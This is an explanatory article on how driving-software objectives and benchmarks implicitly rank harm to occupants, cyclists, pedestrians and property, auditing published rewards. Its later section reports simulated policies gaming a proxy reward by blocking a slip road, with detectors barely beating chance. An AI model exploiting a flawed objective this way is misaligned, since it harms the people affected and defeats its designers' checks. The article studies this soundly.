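# How self-driving cars can trade off harm to occupants, pedestrians and property without anyone intending it

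## How a self-driving car comes to rank one harm above another

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Some companies run these cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel, while other cars need a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software fails. In both cases the software chooses a movement many times a second, and the possible movements rarely carry the same dangers. For example, giving a parked van more room brings the car closer to the oncoming lane, and braking hard for a shape that may be a pedestrian makes a collision from behind more likely.

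Such choices move danger between the occupants, property and third parties, meaning anyone outside the vehicle whom it could harm. Pedestrians and cyclists have the least protection because no vehicle body surrounds them, so road-safety researchers call them vulnerable road users.

A self-driving car ranks harms according to its objective, the function that engineers build or train the driving system to optimise. They call this function a reward if the system maximises it and a cost if the system minimises it. An objective can rank injuries even if no part of it specifies whose injuries matter more. If it adds points for progress along the route and subtracts points for collisions, some amount of progress offsets one collision, even if nobody worked out how much.

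### From sensor data to a movement

For about two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a modular design. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the programs in this chain.

Suppose a car on a city street comes up behind a cyclist while a van approaches in the other lane. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene, and a localisation program works out where the car is on its map. A perception program detects objects in the sensor data and gives each a class, a position and a confidence: cyclist, 20 metres ahead, 90 per cent; van, 60 metres ahead, 98 per cent. A prediction program forecasts where each will go over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably ride straight on but may swing out around a drain cover. The planner then generates possible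 trajectories. The car could stay behind the cyclist, pass at once with a metre to spare, or cross the centre line and leave more room. The planner scores each trajectory against the objective and picks the best. A control program turns that trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes, and the cycle starts again with fresh data.

Staying behind the cyclist takes longer. Passing close puts the cyclist at some risk, and crossing the centre line puts the occupants at risk of hitting the van. The objective combines the delay and both risks into one number for each trajectory.

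Errors in the early stages carry over into the later ones. If perception labels a cyclist a signpost, the prediction program forecasts no movement and the planner gives a close pass a good score, even though the objective is exactly as its designers wrote it. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list this propagation of errors among the drawbacks that turned researchers away from modular designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that developers may tune perception for detection measures that are only weakly related to planning. For example, a detector can raise its average accuracy by getting better at detecting distant parked cars, which rarely affects a manoeuvre, while getting no better at detecting cyclists at dusk.

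### One network for the whole chain

Developers of end-to-end systems replace the chain with a neural network that takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration. They train the whole network together, using the error in its output to adjust every layer, so the network learns to represent the street in whatever way most improves the car's final movement. Engineers call the learned mapping from what the system perceives to what the car does a policy.

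A modular planner uses an explicit objective while the car is driving, so an engineer who dislikes a decision can look up which term outweighed which. In an end-to-end system, the objective has already shaped the policy during training, and the car may run no explicit scoring step. The engineer then has to infer from the car's behavior how it trades, say, a passenger's comfort against a cyclist's clearance. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies this lack of interpretability as a particular difficulty of end-to-end systems, while modular systems are difficult because engineers have to connect the modules and keep them connected.

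In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, described a car that must either drive through a puddle or steer round it into the oncoming lane. One rule can forbid the oncoming lane and another can forbid puddles, but neither determines which should take priority. That depends on whether a vehicle is coming and whether the car has a clear enough view to detect one. He called this a "tiny trolley problem", after the thought experiment about a runaway tram. In a second talk of the same title that June, Elluswamy (2026) added that even comfort varies with the person and the situation, so engineers struggle to write it down.

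Cars that mix the two designs are carrying passengers in 2026. Tesla has gone furthest towards the single network. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the change to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. By June 2026, according to Elluswamy, 1.3 million vehicles had Tesla's driving software, and its taxis ran without a driver in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups the start-ups Wayve and Waabi with Tesla. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and has passed 200 million driverless miles, keeps distinct components. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses sensor data into objects, a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates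 trajectories. A separate validation layer checks every trajectory before the car follows it.

Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo favours also suit a company with a long head start. Companies on the two sides of this debate probably build more similar systems than their publicity suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo trains its components jointly, and Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov holds that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not its architecture. Wayve's diagram of its supposedly pure end-to-end system includes a "safety expert sub-system".

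The validation layer is the more relevant difference for the ranking of harms. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a backstop against any path that breaks a limit or "risks a collision". Every path on a public road carries some chance of a collision, so the layer needs a threshold, and setting it means deciding how much risk is acceptable. Waymo gives no figure for the threshold in either post.

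### Where an objective comes from

Engineers can write the objective by hand. In the research literature that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed, the usual form is a sum of terms, and the more careful versions give each term a weight:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

Someone has to choose the four weights, and the reviewers found no intuitive guidelines for doing so. Many published rewards add the terms up, which amounts to setting every weight to one. Defining the terms also involves judgement. The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed penalty for any collision, so the penalty is the same for a low-speed scrape as for striking a pedestrian at speed. The industry standard defines comfort as the comfort of passengers, and two of the reviewed papers penalise hard braking on those grounds. The reviewers warn that this may conflict with safety, because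 gentler braking gives passengers a smoother ride but lengthens the distance the car needs to stop for someone in front of it. These functions come from research papers, so they are evidence of how engineers tend to write objectives, not of what any company has installed.

Imitation does not need the explicit list. Developers record people driving and train a network to predict what the driver did next with the wheel and pedals, which researchers call behaviour cloning. The training objective rewards similarity to the human and may contain no term for collisions. The network learns from whatever balance the drivers struck between their own convenience and other people's safety. Elluswamy regards this as a strength, and in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he argued that robots trained on human data pick up values "aligned with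 what humans value".

The way people drive shows what they value, and some of those values are bad. The World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars drove past black pedestrians at crosswalks as past white ones, and black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross. A policy that copies drivers faithfully will copy their conduct at crosswalks as well as their good sense about puddles, unless developers select the examples to prevent this. The research studied human drivers, so it does not show that any self-driving car has learned the pattern. But Nebot and Berrio Perez agree that imitation tends to reproduce "human-style biases" along with human skill.

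Inverse reinforcement learning is an intermediate method in which an algorithm uses recordings of expert drivers to infer the weights that would explain their driving. The result is an explicit objective that reflects those drivers' habits.

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earns more reward. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this as the common second stage of training, after developers have produced a competent driver by imitating people. It concentrates on rare and dangerous situations, and its rewards favour wider safety margins, smoothness and fewer interventions by the supervising human. Because that human sits inside the car, rewarding fewer interventions benefits third parties only if the human notices and cares about the danger to them. Elluswamy showed a case where this worked well.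 Tesla's software drove close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver took over. When the scene was replayed in simulation, newer software steered wider.

Waymo also trains its driving software by reinforcement learning, using a simulator and an automated evaluator it calls the Critic. According to Waymo, the Critic checks for faults ranging from unsafe or unlawful driving to uncomfortable braking. Waymo does not give the relative weights of these faults.

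The weights given to different rewards can greatly change how a car drives. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a simulator on a weighted sum of rewards covering things such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort. To get varied traffic, they drew new random weights for every simulated car at the start of each run and gave those weights to the policy as an input. The same network then drove cautiously under some weights and aggressively under others. An engineer who sets the weights once, by feel, also sets how cautious or aggressive the car will be, and may not know which way it will lean.

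### How a harmless weight becomes a harmful one

A specification failure is harmful behaviour that arises because the objective, or the inputs it relies on, does not express what its designers wanted. A likely example is the flat collision penalty, which is the same for every collision. A system that optimises it will treat a scraped bumper and an injured pedestrian as equally bad, even though nobody who writes such a penalty believes they are.

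Distribution shift is a difference between the situations on which developers trained or tuned a system and those it meets on the road. Rowe and colleagues explain why it is a particular problem for systems that learn by imitation. Recordings of competent drivers contain few moments in which the car is badly placed, so a policy that drifts a little soon reaches a position with no example to copy, makes a larger error there, and drifts further. They regard this as a flaw in the method that more recordings alone will not remove.

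The two problems are worse together, because a bad specification can go completely unnoticed in familiar conditions. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a case from earlier work by Knox and colleagues, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the car's path. In a version with invented numbers, the objective subtracts 1 point for each second of standing still and 100 points for a collision, which also ends the run. Developers tune the car on streets where the longest wait, at a red light, is 30 seconds. The car always waits, because it loses at most 30 points by waiting and would lose 100 by crashing, and the test results look good. Then fallen scaffolding closes a street for five minutes. Waiting now loses 300 points and driving into the scaffolding loses 100, so the collision gets the better score.

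The collision penalty was too low from the start. But any penalty above 30 would have produced the same driving on the streets used for tuning, so testing there could not have distinguished a penalty of 100 from one of 10,000. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the best reward weights vary with the context and the manoeuvre, and that none of the papers they reviewed adjusted the reward for either.

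### A lorry on one side and a cyclist on the other

Comparing dangers to different people requires calculating each person's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. The following numbers are invented.

A car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, and its planner can choose between two positions in the lane: A, nearer the cyclist, or B, nearer the lorry. In a million passes, A leads to 2 contacts with the lorry and 4 with the cyclist, while B leads to 5 with the lorry and 2 with the cyclist. On a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (death), a lorry contact does 0.1 of harm to the car's only occupant, and a cyclist contact does 0.5 to the cyclist. For simplicity, nobody else is hurt.

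| Per million passes | Position A | Position B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 6 | 7 | A |
| Harm to the occupant | 0.2 | 0.5 | A |
| Harm to the cyclist | 2.0 | 1.0 | B |
| Harm to everyone | 2.2 | 1.5 | B |

A planner set to minimise collisions or to protect the occupant chooses position A. Minimising repair bills also leads to A, provided that a scrape against a lorry costs more than two-thirds as much to repair as one against a bicycle. Only an objective that counts the cyclist's injuries leads to B, and it can give them less weight than the occupant's. If w is the weight on the cyclist's harm relative to the occupant's, the total weighted harm is 0.2 + 2w at A and 0.5 + w at B. These are equal when w is 0.3, and at higher values the car moves towards the lorry. An engineer who tuned the car on motorways, among lorries but no bicycles, could not tell whether w was 0.1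 or 1.

The engineer who chose to minimise the number of collisions made a reasonable choice and did not mean to favour the occupant, but that choice doubles the cyclist's risk.

The example involves no emergency. From either position, at least 999,993 of every million passes happen without contact, and a passenger would feel no difference between the two. Self-driving systems make the trade-off through small shifts of risk in ordinary driving, and seldom by choosing between two certain deaths. Google's engineers were working on such shifts early. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013) is a patent on a method for setting a car's position within its lane in response to nearby objects. The cycling site road.cc reported that Google's car gave cyclists extra space at a theoretical extra risk of collision to the people inside, as in position B. In 2018, a human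 test driver in a Waymo car was attending to the vehicle ahead and collided with a motorcyclist. Waymo then simulated the scene with its software in control. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the software avoided the collision by slowing down and moving over slightly within its lane.

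## What published objectives imply about acceptable harm

Anyone can audit a published objective by describing a few possible drives, adding up the points each would earn, and checking whether the resulting order makes sense. This requires no car or simulator, and the result does not depend on which algorithm later optimises the objective. The audit shows which outcomes the objective ranks above others, and by how much. A trained car may behave differently, because training may stop short of the best-scoring policy and engineers may add other restraints.

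### Eight checks on nineteen papers

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues gathered 19 papers in which researchers trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. They included every such paper they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from venues that specialise in driving. All 19 appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the results show how researchers wrote objectives in those years and are not direct evidence about the cars that carry passengers in 2026.

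The team arbitrarily picked ten of the papers to examine closely. Only one fully described its reward, its time step, the conditions that ended a run and the rate at which it discounted future points, so the team had to write to the authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks.

| Check | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to drive, beyond the outcomes wanted? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
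| Preference order | Does the reward rank two drives the way people would? | 7 of 9 failed |
| Indifference point | How likely must a crash be before parking scores better? | All 9 accepted far too much risk |
| Learnable loopholes | Does the trained car show bad habits that the reward encourages? | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | Yes in all 10, in the team's judgement |
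| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count one outcome twice? | No tally |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the car drove well? | Yes, all 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem it set? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault. The last three are warnings.

Shaping can work against third parties. A car rewarded only for completed trips gets almost no feedback when it starts learning, so designers add hints, which are points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues distinguish such hints from outcomes that people want for their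 own sake. Fuel costs money, so a correctly weighted fuel term belongs in the objective, and its weight will be too small to discourage the car from accelerating out of danger. Nobody wants a straight steering wheel for its own sake, so a car gains nothing by giving up safety to keep one. Eight of the ten papers included such hints in the reward, and none of the eight separated them from the outcomes the researchers wanted.

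The faults survived because researchers designed the objectives by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the car drive and changed the weights until they were satisfied. This catches any fault that shows up in the test scenes but misses others, such as the low collision penalty in the scaffolding example.

### A crash scored against a parked car

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that is faultless until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They presumed that any reasonable set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a certain crash. They could score both drives under nine of the ten rewards. The tenth, from a lane-changing task in which a collision appeared to be impossible, had no collision term.

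The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards. Jaritz and colleagues (2018) used one of the seven to train a car for a racing video game, so it shouldn't be judged by road safety. The other six were for ordinary roads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) used theirs in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Liang and colleagues (2018), Wang and colleagues (2020) and Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) also trained cars in CARLA. Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a car to use a roundabout, and Min and colleagues (2019) worked on motorway driving.

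| Reward | Points lost for a collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Finish the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | at most 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 or 50 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Min and colleagues | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

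Under the roundabout reward, a car driving at 5 metres per second, its best-scoring speed, earns 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 0.1 for the time taken. If it crashes halfway along the 125-metre route, it has driven for 12.5 seconds and gained 612.5 points. It then loses 10 points for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane, and finishes with 601.5. A parked car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second until the 50-second limit and finishes with −50. The collision penalty would have to exceed 661.5 points, 66 times its actual value, for the crash to score below parking.

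These totals depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, which the team listed so that readers could try others. The team expected the overall result to stay the same under other assumptions, and that seems right with gaps this wide.

Finishing the trip scores highest in every row, so a policy that can drive safely is still rewarded for doing so. Most of that incentive comes from the rule that a collision ends the run. Under the reward of Liang and colleagues, a car that hits a vehicle or a pedestrian halfway through the trip loses 100 points for the collision and some 18,000 that it would have earned on the rest of the route. The larger loss is the same whether the car hits a child or a lamp post, and it shrinks as the car nears its destination.

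### The indifference point

Few real choices are between parking and a certain crash. A more realistic question is how likely a crash must be before an objective rates staying parked as highly as setting out. Knox and colleagues answered it with a standard tool from utility theory. Write G for the total points of a drive, and p for the probability that a trip succeeds. Setting out and staying parked are equally good when

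p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(idle)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

The indifference point is the crash probability, 1 − p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If a success earns 10 points, a crash −10 and staying parked −5, then p is 5/20, or 0.25, so driving has the higher expected score as long as fewer than three trips in four end in a crash. This calculation works only if a crash scores lower than staying parked. If a crash scores higher, as in the seven rewards, driving scores higher than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash.

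Two rewards ranked the outcomes in the right order. One is from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross junctions where its view might be blocked. Their reward adds 1 point for getting across, subtracts 10 for a collision, and subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. With the time penalty included, a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit −1. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same expected score when the probability of a successful crossing, p, is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. This puts the indifference point at a crash risk of 16.5 per cent, or about one crash in every six crossings.

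Cai and colleagues (2019), who trained a car to drive through crowds, wrote the most cautious of the nine objectives. Their crash penalty grows with the square of the speed at impact. A successful trip scores −31.42, waiting scores −120, and a crash at the car's average speed scores about −2,342. Driving and waiting therefore score equally on average when p, the probability of success, is 0.9617, the figure that Knox and colleagues report. (The crash score printed in their appendix, −515.71, leaves out the speed term and would give a p of only 0.82.) With p at 0.9617, the car crashes on 3.8 per cent of its 40-metre trips.

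To compare rewards with people, the team converted each p into the distance driven per crash:

kilometres per crash = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip before the crash. The junction reward gives 0.11 kilometres per crash and the crowd reward 1.02. The human benchmark takes police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often, and multiplies them by 37 to account for illegal drunkenness. Even under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenage drivers.

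The comparison is rough because police records miss many minor bumps, while the simulators register every contact, so the true gap is smaller. But closing it would take thousands of unreported scrapes for every reported crash.

### What one collision is worth

An indifference point compares a crash with a completed trip. The ranking of harms also depends on how an objective weighs one crash against another. The objective's implied exchange rate is the number of events of one kind that count the same as one event of another kind, whether or not anyone chose that number. If the objective is a sum of points, the rate is one penalty divided by the other.

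Often the reward has a single collision penalty, so a collision counts the same whoever or whatever the car hits. Chen et al., Min et al. and Isele et al. each subtracted 10 points for any collision. A review by Abouelazm et al. of rewards published up to 2023 lists a dozen papers with a fixed penalty of this kind and only two that vary it by what the car hits.

Some reward functions penalise a collision no more than events that injure nobody. Wang and colleagues deducted 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, and 10 for each red-light violation, so five violations equalled one collision. Toromanoff and colleagues deducted 1 point whenever a run ended, whether the car had hit something, run a red light, strayed more than 2 metres from its path or stopped for no reason. That penalty equalled the reward for a tenth of a second of driving at the desired speed. For motorway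 driving, Min and colleagues gave half a point for each overtaking manoeuvre, so 20 of them offset the penalty for one collision.

A reward can account for the severity of a collision without distinguishing between people and objects. The penalty that Cai and colleagues used rises from 1,500 points at 1 metre per second to 25,500 at 5, much as injuries worsen with speed, but it is the same for a pedestrian and a static obstacle. The reward therefore gives a car no reason to hit a bollard rather than a person at the same speed.

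The reward used by Liang and colleagues does vary with what the car hits. It subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, so hitting a person is penalised the same as hitting a car and twice as much as hitting a tree. It also subtracts 100 points for every tenth of a second in which the car overlaps the opposite lane. Crossing the centre line for one second, perhaps to give a cyclist room, therefore loses ten times as many points as hitting the cyclist, though a collision also ends the run and forfeits later points.

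An objective can also omit an outcome, which gives that outcome zero weight. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Amodei and colleagues, which says that omission "implicitly expresses indifference". Knox and colleagues listed outcomes that a driving objective should cover, including effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the climate and the public bodies that maintain the roads. All ten rewards omitted at least one outcome on the list. The most common terms were time, progress and collisions. In a reward with only these terms and one value for all collisions, a pedestrian's injury could count only through the collision term.

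The opposite mistake is counting an outcome twice. If an objective penalises both collisions and the cost of repairing the car, damage to the car counts twice but harm to a pedestrian counts only once. This biases the objective towards protecting property, even though neither term looks biased on its own. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, harm to outside objects, and repairs to the car, so that each is counted once.

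They propose money as a common unit for setting the rates, which someone must still choose after the terms are split. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose that one pedestrian collision in 100 is fatal and that an average collision with a post costs $5,000 to repair (both figures are invented). Counting deaths alone, a pedestrian collision is then worth $116,000, or about 23 post collisions. Adding injuries would raise the rate. Any objection to putting a price on a life also applies to the rewards above, which already do so at rates nobody had to defend.

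### A reward from 2025

Objectives have improved in some respects since 2020. Abouelazm and colleagues describe rewards that penalise near misses as well as collisions. Some of these rewards use the time to collision, which is the time before two road users would meet if neither changed speed or course. Abouelazm and colleagues also point out that engineers who write objectives for modular planners face the same difficulties.

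In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) set out to protect vulnerable road users, and their reward function penalizes hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting another vehicle. The car gains 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting another vehicle, and 15 for leaving the road.

Suppose that only these end-of-trip rewards count and that a parked car scores 0. The indifference equation for hitting a person is then

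25p − 15(1 − p) = 0

so that p = 15/40, or 0.375. On these numbers, driving scores at least as well as parking even if the car hits a person on up to 62.5 per cent of its trips. The same sum for hitting a vehicle gives 71.4 per cent. The exchange rates are just as easy to read off. One person is worth one and a half vehicles, and three arrivals make up for five people struck. Leaving the road costs exactly as much as hitting a pedestrian, so a car that could avoid someone only by driving onto the verge would gain nothing from doing so.

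This calculation leaves out the rest of the reward, and including it makes the result worse. The car also earns up to 0.7 points per step for holding its desired speed, and more for progress, while a stationary car earns nothing from either term. Over 22 steps at the desired speed, the speed term alone adds 15.4 points. If a step is one-tenth of a second, as in their simulator, a car that drives well for 2.2 seconds and then hits a cyclist would finish above zero, before any deduction for jerky driving. On that reading, the reward fails the parked-car test as the seven earlier ones do, and the 62.5 per cent is an underestimate.

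The calculation also ignores a second control, which points the other way. Li and Okhrin did not rely on the reward for safety. They calculated the risk to each road user separately and trained the policy to keep the total below a fixed limit, with a multiplier that grows whenever the policy exceeds it:

reward − λ × (risk − limit)

Here λ is the multiplier. The more the policy breaches the limit, the more heavily the objective penalizes each unit of risk, so no fixed ratio between reward points and harm to people describes the whole objective. An auditor who read only the list of rewards would misjudge it. They would also need to examine the limit and how the risk is calculated, neither of which can be inferred from the collision penalties.

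### Scores that rank the finished car

Researchers usually compare policies by a benchmark score, which is also a weighted function. If a team keeps whichever version scores highest, the benchmark becomes part of the objective, even if no training algorithm optimises it.

Earlier versions of the public CARLA leaderboard started from the percentage of the route completed and multiplied it by a factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a static object. Because the factors multiply, the exchange rate comes from their logarithms. Hitting n static objects lowers the score as much as hitting one pedestrian when 0.65ⁿ = 0.50, which gives

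n = ln 0.50 / ln 0.65 = 1.6

Hitting one pedestrian counted as much as hitting 1.6 static objects or 1.4 vehicles. Because the penalties are multiplied, each further victim also lowers the score by less. On a completed route, hitting the first pedestrian removes 50 points, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

The rule also sets a rate of exchange between harm to people and progress along the route. A car that has covered 40 per cent of its route and can go on only by hitting a pedestrian scores 40 if it stops for good, but 50 if it hits the pedestrian and completes the route. Past the halfway mark, stopping scores better. Probably nobody at CARLA intended a pedestrian's protection to depend on the distance already driven, but multiplying progress by penalties has this effect.

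NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests short planned movements against recorded traffic, penalizes collisions with people more strictly. In the original 2024 version, an at-fault collision with a person or a vehicle reduces the score for that scene to zero, and one with a static object halves it. Leaving the drivable area also reduces the score to zero, so here too driving onto the verge gets the same score as hitting a pedestrian. The rest of the score comes from progress, time to collision and comfort, weighted 5, 5 and 2.

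A scene in which the car hits a pedestrian scores zero, but the published result is an average over many scenes. Comfort accounts for one-sixth of a scene's score, so in an otherwise perfect set, hitting a pedestrian in one scene lowers the average as much as failing on comfort in six. Hitting static objects in two scenes lowers it by the same amount. A team comparing two planners by their averages cannot tell which of these failures lowered a score.

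nuPlan, an older benchmark that NAVSIM's scoring draws on, also sets the score to zero for an at-fault collision with a person or vehicle and halves it for a single collision with an object such as a traffic cone. Neither benchmark takes off points when another vehicle runs into the back of the car. There is a practical reason for this. In much of the testing the other vehicles follow recorded paths and cannot brake for a car that was not there when the recording was made, so the planner would get the blame for collisions that a real driver would have prevented. The side effect is that harm to third parties counts only when the car is at fault. Under such a rule, a planner that brakes hard for a shadow with a motorcyclist close behind may lose points for comfort and progress, but none for the motorcyclist.

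The scoring rule can then influence the design. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, trained a planner from recorded driving, with two penalties that keep it close to what the recordings contain. They tried several strengths for each penalty and kept the ones with the best average nuPlan score. On one set of scenes, their finished planner scored 93.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 86.3 when the other vehicles could react. Readers cannot tell from either score how many points were lost for hitting people, hitting cones or making slow progress.

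Regulators' measures distinguish even less between degrees of harm. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision and how far the cars drive between disengagements, when the software switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues observe that miles per disengagement doesn't reflect how bad the averted outcome would have been. Miles per collision counts a scrape the same as a death. Miles per fatality avoids that problem but leaves out nonfatal injuries.

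### Training aids or standards

Researchers wrote these rewards to help a policy learn and never proposed them as a standard for public roads, which is a good answer to much of this criticism. An untrained policy crashes constantly. If each crash carries a large penalty, standing still scores better than driving at that stage, and the policy may settle on standing still and never learn anything else. A realistic penalty would be enormous. If a successful trip earns 25 points and parking earns 0, the penalty for striking a pedestrian must be about 25 million points for driving and parking to score equally at one struck pedestrian per million trips.

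Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but dispute the remedy. How large a penalty a policy can learn from without becoming too cautious to drive depends on how well it already drives, so the penalty should rise as the policy improves. They suggest fixing the true objective at a risk level that people would accept, starting training with a small collision weight, and raising the weight in stages to its true value. Another option is to start with a policy that can already drive. Most of the papers they surveyed don't report doing either. A low penalty may have started as a training aid, but the papers contain no stricter objective to replace it later.

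The researchers' answer works better for some numbers than for others, and it is convincing for indifference points. No researcher who set a 10-point penalty meant to approve of a car that crashes every few hundred metres. Most teams also judged their finished policies by other measures, so the drunk-teenager comparison is little evidence of what they would have allowed on a road.

Small collision penalties help a car explore early in training, but that is no reason to penalise hitting a pedestrian as lightly as hitting a pole. A designer could divide every penalty by a thousand without changing the ratios between them. The simulator already records what the car has hit, so the penalty can depend on it. The ratio matters even if a good policy hits nothing, because it still decides which side gets the extra room in an ordinary pass, as it did between the lorry and the cyclist.

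Research rewards are also getting closer to use in real vehicles. Selim and colleagues, of the truck manufacturer TRATON and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, ran their planner on a full-scale autonomous truck, which followed other vehicles and dealt with overtaking traffic on a snow-covered test track. They present this as qualitative evidence that the planner works under real conditions, though a closed track is very different from a city street. The reward was only one influence on how the truck drove, because the planner first learned by imitation and the training penalised departures from recorded driving. The usual case for lenient penalties is weaker here, since the planner could already drive before any reward was applied and learned from a fixed set of recordings, so it didn't need to crash in order to explore.

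## What simulated drivers learn from flawed objectives

To find out whether a car will act on a flawed objective, researchers have to train a policy and watch it drive. They do this in simulators, where they can change one term of the objective or one network at a time and trace bad behavior to its cause.

### A car that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early test of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). One of their simulated roads is a motorway joined by a slip road. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for human driving in which a driver goes as fast as possible but slows when close to the car in front. A trained policy controls the acceleration of the remaining cars, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind.

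The team's true reward favoured short journeys without much hard acceleration. They then trained policies on a proxy reward that replaced journey time with a seemingly equivalent measure, the average speed of the traffic. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. The motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey time rose too, because the people on the slip road were stuck.

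For example, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road, all with 2 kilometres to go. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 80 seconds. If it waits and takes ten minutes to finish the journey, the other 20 travel at 28 metres per second and arrive in 71 seconds. While the car waits, the average speed is 26.7 metres per second instead of 25, but the average journey time rises from 80 seconds to 97. Waiting saves 20 drivers about nine seconds each and delays the car on the slip road by nearly nine minutes. The policy's own passengers lose out here because the average includes more of the other cars. The harm in the experiment is delay, and nobody is injured.

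Simulated cars merged when the policy's network was small, but above a certain network size they abruptly switched to blocking the slip road, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Three of the four flawed traffic objectives they tried produced an abrupt change like this. The fourth, which gave too little weight to acceleration, did no damage. Giving the policy finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

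So a developer who tests a weaker policy may get no warning about a stronger one. A weak policy can miss a loophole that exists, which may be one reason Knox and colleagues found only a mild case of a learned loophole in the papers they audited. Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad policies automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had checked. In the merging task, two of their three detectors rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one only 53 and 55 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50). The checked policy in that task was a network with a single layer of four hidden units, so we can't use the sizes at which behaviour changed to predict the size at which a modern network's behaviour would change.

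### Learning from people who seldom crash

A policy that learns purely by imitation has no reward to exploit, but it has little data on the situations where the trade-off matters most. Human drivers seldom crash and almost never have to choose between hitting one thing and hitting another, so logs of their driving contain few examples of either. The network still produces a steering angle when it faces such a choice, but no example has taught it whether to avoid a cyclist or a lorry.

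Adding a reward does not fill this gap if the policy still learns only from recordings. A second network, called a critic, estimates how much reward each movement will eventually earn. Selim and colleagues explain that these estimates become unreliable for movements that rarely appear in the recordings, and that training then pushes the policy towards movements whose reward the critic overestimates. They use several critics and lower a movement's average score in proportion to how much the critics' estimates differ.

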